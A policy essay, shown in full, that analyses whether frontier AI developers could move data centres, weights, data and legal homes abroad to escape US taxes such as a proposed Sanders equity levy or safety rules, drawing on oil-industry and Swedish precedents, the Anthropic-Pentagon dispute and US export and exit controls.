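If opposition to data centres causes long delays, it could push them abroad more effectively than most of the tax proposals. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that companies can build somewhere as welcoming as Texas. In northern Virginia, connecting a new data centre to the grid can take up to seven years, though many operators avoid the wait by generating their own power with gas turbines. Generating their own power can save a year or more, and without it American projects would take about as long as German ones. GE Vernova, a leading manufacturer, has sold all the turbines it can make through 2028, so a developer building abroad might have to wait for turbines too.

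In November, anger about data centres and electricity prices helped elect a wave of Democrats who had promised to restrict the industry, according to Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. Technology companies have responded by offering communities more money, asking for less public money and keeping fewer secrets. The Senate has passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, which now goes to the House. If the bill shortened delays by six months, it would be worth about as much to a data centre as typical state tax incentives.

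Collins (2026) reported in September, in *‘They seem to have more money than God’*, that states have been cutting billions of dollars of tax exemptions for data centres. Losing these exemptions costs a typical site about 3.4 per cent of its value. A company could avoid that loss by building in another state, without having to deal with a foreign government. When one state ends its exemption, other states are therefore likely to gain more than other countries. If every state ended its exemption, foreign sites would become more attractive.

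America had 78 per cent of new compute in early 2026, but companies chose most of the sites for those chips before the opposition became so strong. The effect on foreign building may therefore not show up until 2028. So far, the clearest change is better terms for local communities.

### The Gulf, Europe and Malaysia

The Gulf is the most plausible destination for very large data centres. Its project pipeline is worth $153 billion, according to MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026), though President Trump's threat to tax American companies that build abroad has made the projects riskier. The $153 billion is less than a quarter of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend in 2026 alone. It would buy about 3 to 6 gigawatts of capacity at Stargate's and Prometheus's costs per gigawatt.

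The biggest plan is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati company G42 would work with several American companies. It includes a 1-gigawatt site for OpenAI. In 2025, Epoch AI listed the whole campus as planned for 2030. It also listed a 1.5-gigawatt Saudi campus at Neom, whose first 300 megawatts should open in 2028. The dates and sizes of such projects often change.

The UAE is attractive mainly because companies can build there quickly. Its officials can tell state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority, so a data centre takes about 22 months from approval to first operation. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, this speed helps make a site there worth 3.5 per cent more than one in the United States. But this estimate leaves out the war in Iran, during which an Iranian drone struck an Amazon data centre. By one estimate, the price of war insurance in the Gulf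 rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. A short war would make the UAE site worth 1.7 per cent less than the American one, and a long war 7.8 per cent less.

Europe has many plans for AI data centres but little compute. The European Union has under 5 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute, and all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less compute than New Carlisle. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building "AI Gigafactories", but a year later no one had started building. France has been more active, and has identified sites where companies can build quickly. One French campus should reach 1 gigawatt with about 500,000 chips, and Epoch's list gave its planned opening date as 2028. By then the largest American sites should have about twice as much power.

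Malaysia shows that a country can host a very large site without being rich or having a frontier developer of its own. At 473 MW, DayOne's Nusajaya data centre in Johor was the fifth largest by power in Epoch AI's data on November 27, though Meta's Prometheus soon overtook it. If other countries can do the same, American developers will have more places to rent.

A host country would not necessarily gain control over the models. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between what a country's companies do and what takes place on its territory. It links Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold only one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam. Neither kind of connection is enough to give a government control. Still, a host government can inspect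 a building on its territory, tax it and threaten its power supply, and it has a harder time doing such things to a company that only sells online.

### Copying the weights

A developer can move its model's weights much faster than it can move a data centre. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer that in about 27 minutes, and one a tenth as fast would need about four and a half hours. The developer would be sending a copy, so it would not have to interrupt its service.

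Anyone who wanted to use the copy would need chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding this model would take at least 25 of them, though compressing the weights would reduce that number. Many companies and governments could manage that. A developer with a billion users needs far more, and OpenAI used about half of its 1.7 million H100 equivalents to serve its users.

A copy of a model's weights would also lose commercial value quickly, so the weights alone are not enough to move a frontier business. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a model on a local data centre falls behind unless the provider keeps updating it. According to Epoch, the largest data centre's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a developer stuck with last year's chips would have trouble training a competitive successor.

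A copy of a dangerous model may still be enough to cause harm. Someone who only wanted to use it for a cyberattack might need a few dozen chips for a few weeks and no updates. For safety, then, one stolen or carelessly stored copy could matter more than losing an entire data centre to another country.

### Training data, user data and licences

The text used for training is also easy to copy. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, which would take up about 60 terabytes at four bytes each. The faster connection could transfer that in about 13 hours. Images and video need far more space, but a company could still move them in weeks. Developers generate synthetic data with their own models, though Stanford HAI reports that it has not replaced real data in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training.

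Permission to use the data may be harder to move than the data itself. A developer's licence to train on a newspaper's archive might cover only one company or country, or might not be transferable without the newspaper's consent. If the developer changed its parent company, it might have to renegotiate, and the newspaper could ask for more money if it knew the developer was in a hurry.

Copyright law could also attract training to another country. Japan and Singapore, for example, let companies copy protected works for computational analysis under fairly broad conditions, which would be a reason to train there even without a new American tax. A developer that did so might still face legal claims in other countries where it sold the model.

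A developer learns where its model fails from users' conversations and corrections, and it receives this data only as long as people use its product. If it moved its training to Abu Dhabi but kept its European customers, it would need a lawful way to send their personal data there under European privacy law. It could instead store and process the data in Europe, at some extra cost. Losing access to the European market would be much worse, because the developer couldn't buy an equivalent stream of data from anyone else.

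### Spreading out, or leaving the planet

Developers may not need a single enormous site. They can train a copy of the model in each of several data centres, using different data, then combine the results and repeat. But with a trillion weights, each exchange would take the same 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection. If the data centres exchanged results after every ten-second training step, their chips would be idle almost all of the time.

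The developer could buy a connection 100 times as fast, which would cut each exchange to 16 seconds. Or it could exchange results only every 500 steps, about once every 83 minutes, and keep training while the data travelled. Less frequent exchanges can make training less efficient, so the developer might need more computing power to get an equally good model.

Splitting a training run across several sites would make it easier to build abroad, since ten 100 MW sites are easier to find than one gigawatt site. But the developer would still need just as many chips from the same suppliers. If the sites were in ten countries, any of those governments could interrupt the run.

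Every data centre on Epoch's list of the largest is on the ground. A data centre in orbit would not need a grid connection or face objections from neighbours, but a 1-gigawatt one would need about 3 square kilometres of solar panels, assuming they turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. It would also need large radiators, because there is no air to carry away the heat, and technicians could not easily replace a failed chip.

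Moving a data centre into orbit wouldn't put it beyond the reach of governments either. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, so a company trying to escape American rules would have to find a foreign country willing to register its data centre. It would also need a foreign launch provider.

The following estimates for each input are rough. They assume that the developer has somewhere to go and that no government blocks the move.

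| Input | Time to move | Cost | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | About 6 months if a powered building is ready, otherwise years | About $12 billion in lost revenue per gigawatt, plus shipping | The chips' owner, often a cloud company; the home government |
| Next data centre | About 2 years in the UAE or the United States, 3½ in Germany | $26–57 billion per gigawatt, much of which the developer would also spend at home | Chip suppliers and their governments; the host government and its utilities |
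| Rented compute | Days to months if capacity is available, otherwise years | Rent, with a high premium at short notice | Cloud companies and the governments they answer to |
| Weights | Minutes to hours | Almost nothing to copy; billions to serve and improve | The home government; whoever controls access to the file |
| Training data | Hours to weeks | Little beyond storage and transfer | Anyone with legal rights over the data |
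| Data licences | Weeks to months if new terms are needed | Legal costs and possibly higher fees | Rights holders |
| User data | Hours to weeks to copy; longer if the law requires new safeguards | Separate storage and legal compliance; far more if users are lost | Privacy regulators; customers; governments that control market access |

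## What happens when a government takes a share of a company?

A data centre is easy for a government to take because it is so hard to move. Suppose investors consider spending $10 billion on one that should bring in $15 billion over its life, after running costs. They want at least $11 billion back, so the government can ask for at most $4 billion before they build. Once the data centre is built, its equipment might sell for only $6 billion elsewhere, so the investors would keep it running even if the government took nearly $9 billion. Investors who expect the government to take that much won't build.

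Economists call this the hold-up problem. Raymond Vernon described a version of it in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Governments that wanted a mine or an oil field offered foreign companies generous terms, but gained the stronger bargaining position once the companies had made investments they couldn't recover. Vernon called the original deal an "obsolescing bargain".

Investors don't have to be sure that the government will break its word to abandon a project. In the example, a 45 per cent chance of losing $9 billion would be enough to stop it. If the data centre were expected to bring in only $12 billion, a 17 per cent chance of ending up with $6 billion would be enough. It therefore takes a much lower perceived risk of expropriation (a government taking ownership or control, with or without compensation) to stop an ordinary project than a very profitable one.

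Unlike a mine, a frontier developer constantly needs new money, because its models go out of date within a year or so and its chips within a few years. A government that took half of a developer would get half of what already existed, but investors could put next year's money into another country, and staff could leave.

### Venezuela's oil engineers

Venezuela nationalised its oil industry in 1976, so the state already owned the oil company PDVSA when much of its staff joined a strike against President Hugo Chávez in December 2002. Output fell from about 3 million barrels a day to well under 1 million. Chávez broke the strike by dismissing about 18,000 people, nearly half the workforce, including many engineers and managers.

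Many former PDVSA employees found work in Texas, Mexico, the Persian Gulf and Alberta, where oil sands companies needed people who understood very heavy oil. Others went to Colombia, where former PDVSA managers helped build up Pacific Rubiales, which made a neglected heavy-oil field into the country's largest. Colombia's output roughly doubled between 2005 and 2013, to about 1 million barrels a day, though better terms for oil companies and improved security also helped. PDVSA recovered much of its output within a year but, by most outside estimates, never got back to its pre-strike level.

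This precedent is worrying for AI, because a developer depends even more than an oil company on what its staff know, and it has no oil field to rely on if it loses them. But Chávez fired these engineers; they didn't leave over a tax or a change of shareholders. A government that took half of a developer would presumably try to keep its researchers.

In 2007, Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, took majority stakes in four heavy-oil projects from foreign companies, demanding at least 60 per cent of each for the state oil company, PDVSA. The companies had spent billions of dollars on the projects, and the price of oil had since risen several-fold. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused and left, and arbitrators later awarded ConocoPhillips more than $8 billion. Chevron, Total, BP and Norway's Statoil accepted smaller stakes and stayed, because they couldn't take the oil with them and a minority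 share was worth more to them than a lawsuit.

### Norway's 78 per cent

Norway taxes oil profits at 78 per cent. The state also owns two-thirds of Equinor, formerly Statoil, and holds direct stakes in many fields. Companies still invest more than 200 billion kroner (about $20 billion) a year there.

Norway's 78 per cent tax on oil profits does little to discourage investment, partly because companies can earn those profits only where the oil is, and partly because the state shares the costs. A company that spends 100 kroner on a new well gets about 78 back through lower taxes or a refund, so it risks about 22 kroner of its own for 22 per cent of the income. Its percentage return is about the same as it would be without the tax. Under Senator Sanders's equity levy, private investors would supply all of the new money but get only half of the new shares. A 50 per cent levy could therefore discourage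 investment far more than Norway's tax does.

Norway has also changed its terms after companies had invested. When the oil price quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, Norway added a special tax that covered fields already in production. The companies complained but stayed, and Norway eased the terms when the price collapsed in 1986. Its terms have been fairly predictable since, which probably matters to companies as much as the tax rate.

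### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Sweden came closest to a general levy on shares. In 1975 the trade-union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that larger companies issue new shares worth 20 per cent of their profits to union-controlled funds each year. In a company with a 10 per cent annual return, the funds would have owned a majority of the shares after about 35 years.

Parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983. Taxes on profits and payrolls financed five funds, which bought existing shares on the stock market. No single fund could hold more than 8 per cent of a listed company's votes. The funds owned only a few per cent of the market when a centre-right government abolished them in the early 1990s.

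Several of Sweden's richest business families left in this period. The packaging company Tetra Pak moved its headquarters to Switzerland in 1981, and Hans Rausing, whose family owned it, moved to Britain in 1982. Ingvar Kamprad, the founder of IKEA, put the company under a Dutch foundation the same year. But Kamprad had emigrated in 1973, before Meidner published the plan, and Sweden's very high taxes on income, wealth and inheritance gave all these families other reasons to leave. The Wallenbergs, who controlled a far larger part of Swedish industry, stayed.

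Much of the work also stayed in Sweden. IKEA kept developing its products in Älmhult, the town where it began, and Tetra Pak kept a large research centre in Lund. Owners left and companies moved their legal headquarters abroad, as they did from California and the United States in the tax avoidance cases, but most of the engineers stayed.

### What the Sanders bill would take

Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026, and it went straight to a committee. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* called it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill would go much further than Sweden did. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to the Treasury, which would pay nothing for them. The resulting fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current valuations,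 according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

The levy would fall on companies with annual receipts above $200 million from AI data centres, AI hardware, advanced robots or AI models that took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train. These would include Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) notes. A company that underpaid would owe 60 per cent of its shares instead of 50.

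Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI business, and the levy would apply only to that part. A non-AI company could not own the new AI company, share directors with it, borrow from it or form a joint venture with it. Axios doubts that anyone could clearly separate the AI business from the rest of a company like Microsoft. The split would also make the levy harder to bear. Google can currently pay for AI research out of its advertising profits, but its separated AI business would have to borrow, rely on its own income or sell new shares, and it would have to give the Treasury a free share for each one it sold.

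Each company would have to issue new shares of every class in proportion, so the Treasury would get half the votes as well as half the value, even in companies whose founders hold special shares with extra votes. Many small shareholders never vote, so the government would win most contested votes. In *Sharing the Algorithm*, the law article behind the bill, Bearer-Friend and Polcz (2025) did not envisage a controlling stake.

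A seven-member commission would cast these votes. The president would nominate its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders and could remove them only for neglect or misconduct. No more than four could belong to one party. Shareholders could not sue the directors the commission chose for putting public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit. Sanders wants Americans to have "the ability to slow it down".

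This is an important difference from a cash tax. A developer that left to escape the commission's safety demands would be engaging in safety arbitrage in the strict sense, even if it would willingly have paid the same amount in cash.

However, the commission might not demand much. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* warns that public ownership would give the government a reason to remove regulations, because it would profit from the companies' growth. Avi-Yonah notes that the government would also have a reason to be careful, because voters might blame it for harm caused by an AI company it owned. The bill also forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate competitors, so it probably could not make OpenAI and Anthropic slow down together, and it might hesitate to slow only one of them.

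### Who could still get out

Because the levy would be so large, Sanders proposed adding stricter rules on inversions to section 7874 of the tax code. The rules would apply to some companies that leave but not others.

| Move | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The company adopts an Irish parent with the same owners | Caught | Former shareholders own more than half |
| It merges with a larger foreign company, but its executives run the group from California | Usually caught | Management is American, and so is at least 25% of the group's staff, pay, assets or income |
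| It makes the same merger, and the executives move abroad | Missed | Neither test applies |
| It keeps its owners but puts 25% of its staff, pay, assets and income in Ireland | Missed | The bill exempts companies with substantial business in their new home |
| Its founders resign and start a new company abroad | Missed | The new company has not acquired the old one |

A developer worth $1 trillion would struggle to use the merger route because it would need a foreign partner worth at least as much, and only a few foreign companies, such as TSMC and Saudi Aramco, are that large. The exemption for real business would be more practical, although the Treasury could raise the 25 per cent threshold.

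Founders who started afresh would have to leave behind the weights, the code and their colleagues' unvested shares. This would be a serious loss, but their new company might still succeed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 without OpenAI's weights, and it became one of OpenAI's main rivals within a few years. But they stayed in the same city and had access to the same investors and cloud companies.

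The founders might not have to emigrate. If they registered a company in Ireland from the start and hired all its researchers in San Francisco, the anti-inversion clause would not apply, because the company would never have acquired an American one. The levy might still apply, because the bill imposes it on "any corporation or partnership" with enough AI revenue and doesn't require the company to be American. But if the levy covers foreign companies, the anti-inversion clause is largely unnecessary, and the Treasury would have trouble forcing an Irish company to issue shares to it.

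Reboot, a technology publication, suggests closing this gap by applying an equity levy to any company with enough sales in the United States, wherever its legal home is. A foreign company that refused to pay could lose its American customers. Without such a rule, the bill would give future founders a strong reason to choose a foreign legal home, but little reason to put their laboratory abroad.

Delay also gives companies time to move assets out of a government's reach. When France was preparing to nationalise its remaining large private banks in 1981, investors friendly to the managers of one of them, Paribas, took control of its Swiss subsidiary before the law passed. Congress would probably debate Sanders's levy for months, and the levy would take effect 90 days after becoming law. An American developer could use that time to sell outside investors a foreign laboratory and the right to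 use the developer's models.

### Would investors believe it was the last levy?

Sanders calls the levy a one-time tax, but no Congress can stop a later Congress from repeating it. A second 50 per cent levy would reduce the private owners' share from a half to a quarter, and a third levy would reduce it to an eighth. Avi-Yonah similarly objects that collecting shares every year could completely dilute private shareholders. *Sharing the Algorithm* also insists on a single levy, because even a low annual rate would eventually give the government control.

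Owners who feared a second levy would have more reason to move the company. Under the break-even condition, a developer facing the levy gains by moving if it would lose less than 54 per cent of its value by doing so. If the owners thought there was a 40 per cent chance of a second levy, they would expect to keep 40 per cent of the company instead of 50, and that limit would rise to about 63 per cent.

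The bill would give Congress a reason to take more from the companies later. The fund is supposed to pay out 5 per cent of its value each year, about $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each American. It may not make payouts that require it to sell shares. Roll Call reports that Sanders expects the money to come from dividends, though he acknowledges that many AI companies make no profit. Private shareholders would own the other half of the companies and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total. That is about what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expected to spend in 2026, mostly on data centres. If the dividends fell short, Congress would have to disappoint millions of people or find the money elsewhere.

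On the other hand, the government would lose money if it frightened investors away, because it would own half of every company they stopped funding. It didn't have that reason for restraint before the first levy. I would find this argument more persuasive if politicians were reliably patient.

Supporters of the levy accept that it would reduce investment. *Sharing the Algorithm* expects it to slow AI progress in two ways, by making shares less attractive to buy and by letting public representatives delay harmful projects, but argues that the present harms of AI are worse than slower progress. Someone worried about safety might even welcome slower progress at home, as long as the investment didn't go to developers in other countries instead.

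### A tax or a taking?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, which usually means the property's market value. Congress can tax without compensating anyone. The legality of the levy therefore depends on whether it is a tax or a taking.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that Sanders' plan to take half of a company is plainly a taking. The Supreme Court once found a taking where a landlord had to accept a cable-television box on a small part of a roof, and half of a company is much more than that. Sanders also wants control, which is a central part of ownership. If calling the plan a tax were enough to stop it being a taking, Congress could take over someone's house and call that a tax payable in the right to use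 land.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that issuing new shares only dilutes the value of existing shares and doesn't confiscate them. They also have a precedent in a 1929 Supreme Court decision upholding a Maryland tax that oyster packers paid in shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. Courts are more likely to find a tax when the government collects something interchangeable, such as money, and a taking when it demands a particular piece of property. *Sharing the Algorithm* notes that no court has decided whether publicly traded shares are interchangeable in this sense.

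Sanders's levy would take half of a company's stock, along with its votes, whereas Maryland took a tenth of the oyster shells. The bill also sets no dollar amount, so a court could not check whether the government had taken too much. An ordinary tax is a debt of a specific number of dollars, which the government may collect in property if necessary. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that a Minnesota county could sell a woman's home to collect her unpaid property tax but could not keep more than she owed. A court seems more likely than not to call a levy of half the stock, with votes, a taking, though a smaller levy without votes would have a better chance of being upheld.

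If the government had to pay market value for its share, it would owe something like $7 trillion, about a year of federal spending, and would probably drop the plan. If it did pay, the owners would lose little money and have little financial reason to leave, though some might still object to sharing control. The courts might take years to decide whether it had to pay, and companies would be choosing sites for new projects in the meantime, so the uncertainty could be worse for investment than either ruling.

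Governments can also get shares without a levy. President Trump has acquired stakes in more than twenty companies during his second term, including the chipmaker Intel, and according to Avi-Yonah the government announced in May that it would put $2 billion into nine quantum-computing companies. These companies were paid for their shares, so their decision to stay is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a levy that pays them nothing. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz report that Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have discussed a voluntary way for the public to own shares in AI companies. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that a law would be safer for the industry than private bargains with a president, because companies would know the terms.

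### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The closest AI case of state coercion was a contract dispute. Anthropic had agreed to supply its Claude models to the US Department of Defense for up to $200 million, but its terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), but the company refused.

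Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. OpenAI signed a deal with the department within hours. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) says that governments had mostly kept such labels for Chinese and Russian companies, and that a company that depended on Amazon's cloud and Nvidia's chips could not survive a ban on all business with contractors. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* reports that investors had put in half of that money only a month earlier.

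This was the hold-up problem in a new form. Investors had put money into a company that relied on suppliers who also needed the government's business, and Hegseth threatened to use that dependence. The formal order in March was much narrower than his announcement. It removed Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department, but let contractors keep doing other business with Anthropic.

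The courts have disagreed about whether even this was legal. In August a federal judge in California called the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing military work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, and Morse expects all of its judges to rehear the case (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

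London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, reportedly wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, encouraging the company to expand in London. Anthropic, which already employed about 200 people in the city, later announced new offices there with room for 800. The National quotes Rowan Wilkinson, a researcher at Chatham House, who thought the dispute might have sped up the expansion and that the move could be a signal to the Trump administration. But she thought it would probably have happened within a few years anyway, because of London's AI researchers and its access to European customers.

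OpenAI, which had just won the contract that Anthropic lost, announced in the same week that it would more than double its British workforce. It was expanding in London despite being on good terms with the Pentagon, which suggests that the dispute was not the main cause of Anthropic's expansion there. But Britain was losing compute even as it attracted researchers. OpenAI had also just abandoned a large data-centre project in north-east England, citing energy costs and worries about copyright law.

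Anthropic kept its headquarters in San Francisco and its legal home in Delaware, and the extra desks in London may mostly go to people it hires in Britain. The threat didn't scare investors away either, since the company's valuation more than doubled between February and May. Revenue was growing so fast that losing the contract hardly mattered. Third-quarter revenue alone was 85 times the size of the contract.

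Moving to Britain would not have solved Anthropic's problem, because its most important suppliers were American and the Pentagon could have labelled a British company a supply-chain risk even more easily. By contrast, a company that escaped an equity levy would keep the half of its stock that the levy would have taken. Anthropic's decision to stay is therefore only weak evidence of how developers would respond to such a levy.

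In this dispute, Anthropic wanted stricter limits on its models than its home government did. If it had left the country, it would have done so to keep those limits, whereas the usual assumption is that developers leave to escape strict safety rules.

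## Could a government stop a developer from leaving?

If Anthropic had tried to leave the United States during its dispute with the Pentagon, President Trump could probably have stopped it without asking Congress. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, the Redwood Research essay, makes the general case. It imagines a developer that wants to be out of the American government's reach altogether. The argument goes roughly like this:

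1. The developer would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it.
2. It could not do so secretly. Hundreds or thousands of people would know, and smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time, while the developer would need to move millions.
3. The president could forbid the export of the chips and block the payments and transfers the move required. Any bank, cloud company or shipper that helped would be breaking the law too.
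4. A developer that abandoned its American assets to get out would fall behind the rivals that stayed.

Exit controls are laws or orders that stop a company, its chips, its weights or its staff from leaving a country. They matter a great deal to the claim about safety, which mostly depends on where the work is done. They matter less if a developer only wants a lower tax bill, because it can move its legal home abroad (an inversion) without moving any chips.

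### Chips

The Commerce Department controls chip exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security. A company that ships its own servers abroad is exporting them even if it doesn't sell them. The president can have the bureau add products or countries to its list, and Congress has exempted these decisions from most of the court review that applies to other regulations.

The rules in force today would not stop a move to Europe, however. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and on November 19, 2026 it formally removed most of it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)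 describes what replaced it. For a developer that wants to install advanced chips abroad, the position is now roughly this:

| Destination | Developer with its headquarters in the US | The same developer after moving its headquarters to Dublin |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, Finland, Canada | No licence | No licence |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | No licence, but the exporter must report the shipment | Licence |
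| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Licence | Licence |

The second row shows that the government already treats a developer that expands abroad more gently than one that has left. In the first row, Redwood's argument depends on the president issuing a new rule, which he could do quickly. BIS (2026) announced the November rule on the 15th, and it took effect four days later, with public comment open until January. A developer would need about a month just to remove and ship the chips from one data centre.

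The November rule also covers some chips that are already abroad. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. This applies even if the data centre takes on the customer after the chips arrive. The Commerce Department could use the same method against an American developer that emigrates, by forbidding data centres with American chips to serve it, though the November rule does not cover such developers. The department also kept a rule that extends its controls to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, which gives it power over nearly every chip a frontier developer might want to buy.

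### Weights

Redwood's essay says that moving a developer's intellectual property abroad would be illegal. One reader objected that no export rule covered weights. That is now correct, because the November rule deleted the category that covered them. A developer no longer needs a licence simply because it is sending advanced weights abroad. At the time of the objection, the Diffusion Rule still required licences on paper for the weights of closed models (those whose weights the developer has not published) if training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Nobody was enforcing this, but in mid-2026 the law firm Pillsbury was still advising exporters to check whether their weights came under the rule.

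But the government has shown that it can restrict a particular model overnight. On June 12, 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both from general use. The department lifted the controls on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic had added more safeguards in the meantime (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

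The controls relied on a new legal theory. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as something it could control. It also counted giving someone access to the model as an export. If courts accepted this theory, the government could stop a developer's new office in Dublin from using the developer's own model. But courts may not accept it, and the controls ended too soon for a serious test. The relevant regulation also concerns the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will get the technology. That risk would be easier to argue for a move to Abu Dhabi than for one to Dublin.

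OpenAI did not wait for a court to decide. It limited the first release of three GPT-5.6 models after talking to officials, although it said it did not want government reviews to become the long-term default (Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026)).

Border checks can't stop someone from sending a model's weights abroad, because the file takes less than half an hour to copy. Controls on weights instead rely on the threat of prison for the people responsible, who could face up to 20 years under export-control law. That threat should deter executives who want to keep doing business with Americans, but it would do less to deter a thief.

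### Money, banks and suppliers

The president's broadest power comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once he declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, he can block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The foreign-interest condition is easy to meet, because a developer moving to Ireland would need an Irish landlord, an Irish bank and probably an Irish parent company. An American company's departure is less obviously a threat from abroad, but Redwood expects courts to accept that frontier AI outside American control is one. Presidents have already used the act to restrict American investment in foreign chipmaking.

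In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not let the president impose tariffs. Redwood's essay says an exit control is significantly different from a tariff because it would be a prohibition rather than a tax. That seems right, since the act explicitly allows the president to block and prohibit transactions.

Two exemptions in the act may be more of a problem for the president. He can't use the act to restrict the export of "information or informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption to stop Trump's first attempt to ban the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that weights are information. The exemption doesn't protect some material that export-control law already restricts, so the government may have weakened its case when it deleted the category for weights in November. The act also exempts transactions that ordinarily go with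 travel, so the president can't use it to keep researchers from flying to London and paying rent there.

The US president could still put the developer on a sanctions list. Nearly every large bank in the world needs access to dollars, so these banks would drop the developer as a customer, and it would then struggle even to pay salaries. But sanctions would also hurt the developer's American staff, customers and shareholders, so the president might hesitate to do more than threaten sanctions.

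A threat may also be enough to deter suppliers. The government can warn chipmakers that they will lose the American software and equipment they depend on. Courts can be slow to help. Anthropic waited about five months for the August ruling in its favour in the Pentagon dispute, so a developer trying to emigrate could be delayed by about half a year even if it won its case.

Developers have less to gain from moving when the government blocks more attempts. In the earlier example, with a moving cost of 3 per cent, an exit tax of 5 per cent and half of all attempts blocked, a developer facing the equity levy gained by leaving if it would lose less than 41 per cent of its value. If the government blocked nine attempts in ten, companies would on average pay the 3 per cent moving cost ten times for every successful move, or 30 per cent of their value instead of 6. The 41 per cent limit would then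 fall to about 12 per cent, and under the 31 per cent profit tax moving would not pay at all.

### Why the government might fail, or not try

The best evidence against Redwood is that the government allows so many chips to be sold abroad, and Trump has even allowed some sales to China. The essay responds that chip sales earn profits for American companies and make other countries rely on American technology, whereas a departing developer would take its profits with it. The government can also stop chip sales later, but it would have trouble making a developer come back. This last difference is important, but only to an administration that thinks several years ahead.

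A developer could also leave gradually, so that no single step looked like leaving. It could put each new data centre abroad, hire in London and Dublin, and let its American sites age. The shift would still be fairly quick, because the chips it has today will be a small part of its total within two or three years. Redwood expects a backlash against gradual moves too, and the developer would still depend on American banks and cloud companies. But the current chip rules do little to prevent a gradual move, and nobody has said how much foreign building is too much.

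Moving to an ally might be easier. Mistral, a French developer founded by former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers, buys American chips without objection from Washington. Redwood's essay expresses doubt that the government would be as relaxed about a leading American company moving abroad. The United States has put heavy pressure on allies before, for instance to restrict chip exports to China and to make European companies comply with its sanctions on Iran. Several readers of the essay thought the bigger problem was that a developer would have nowhere to go. Canada depends heavily on American trade, and Europe has much less money to invest. One reader put venture investment in 2025 at $340 billion in the United States and $58 billion in Europe.

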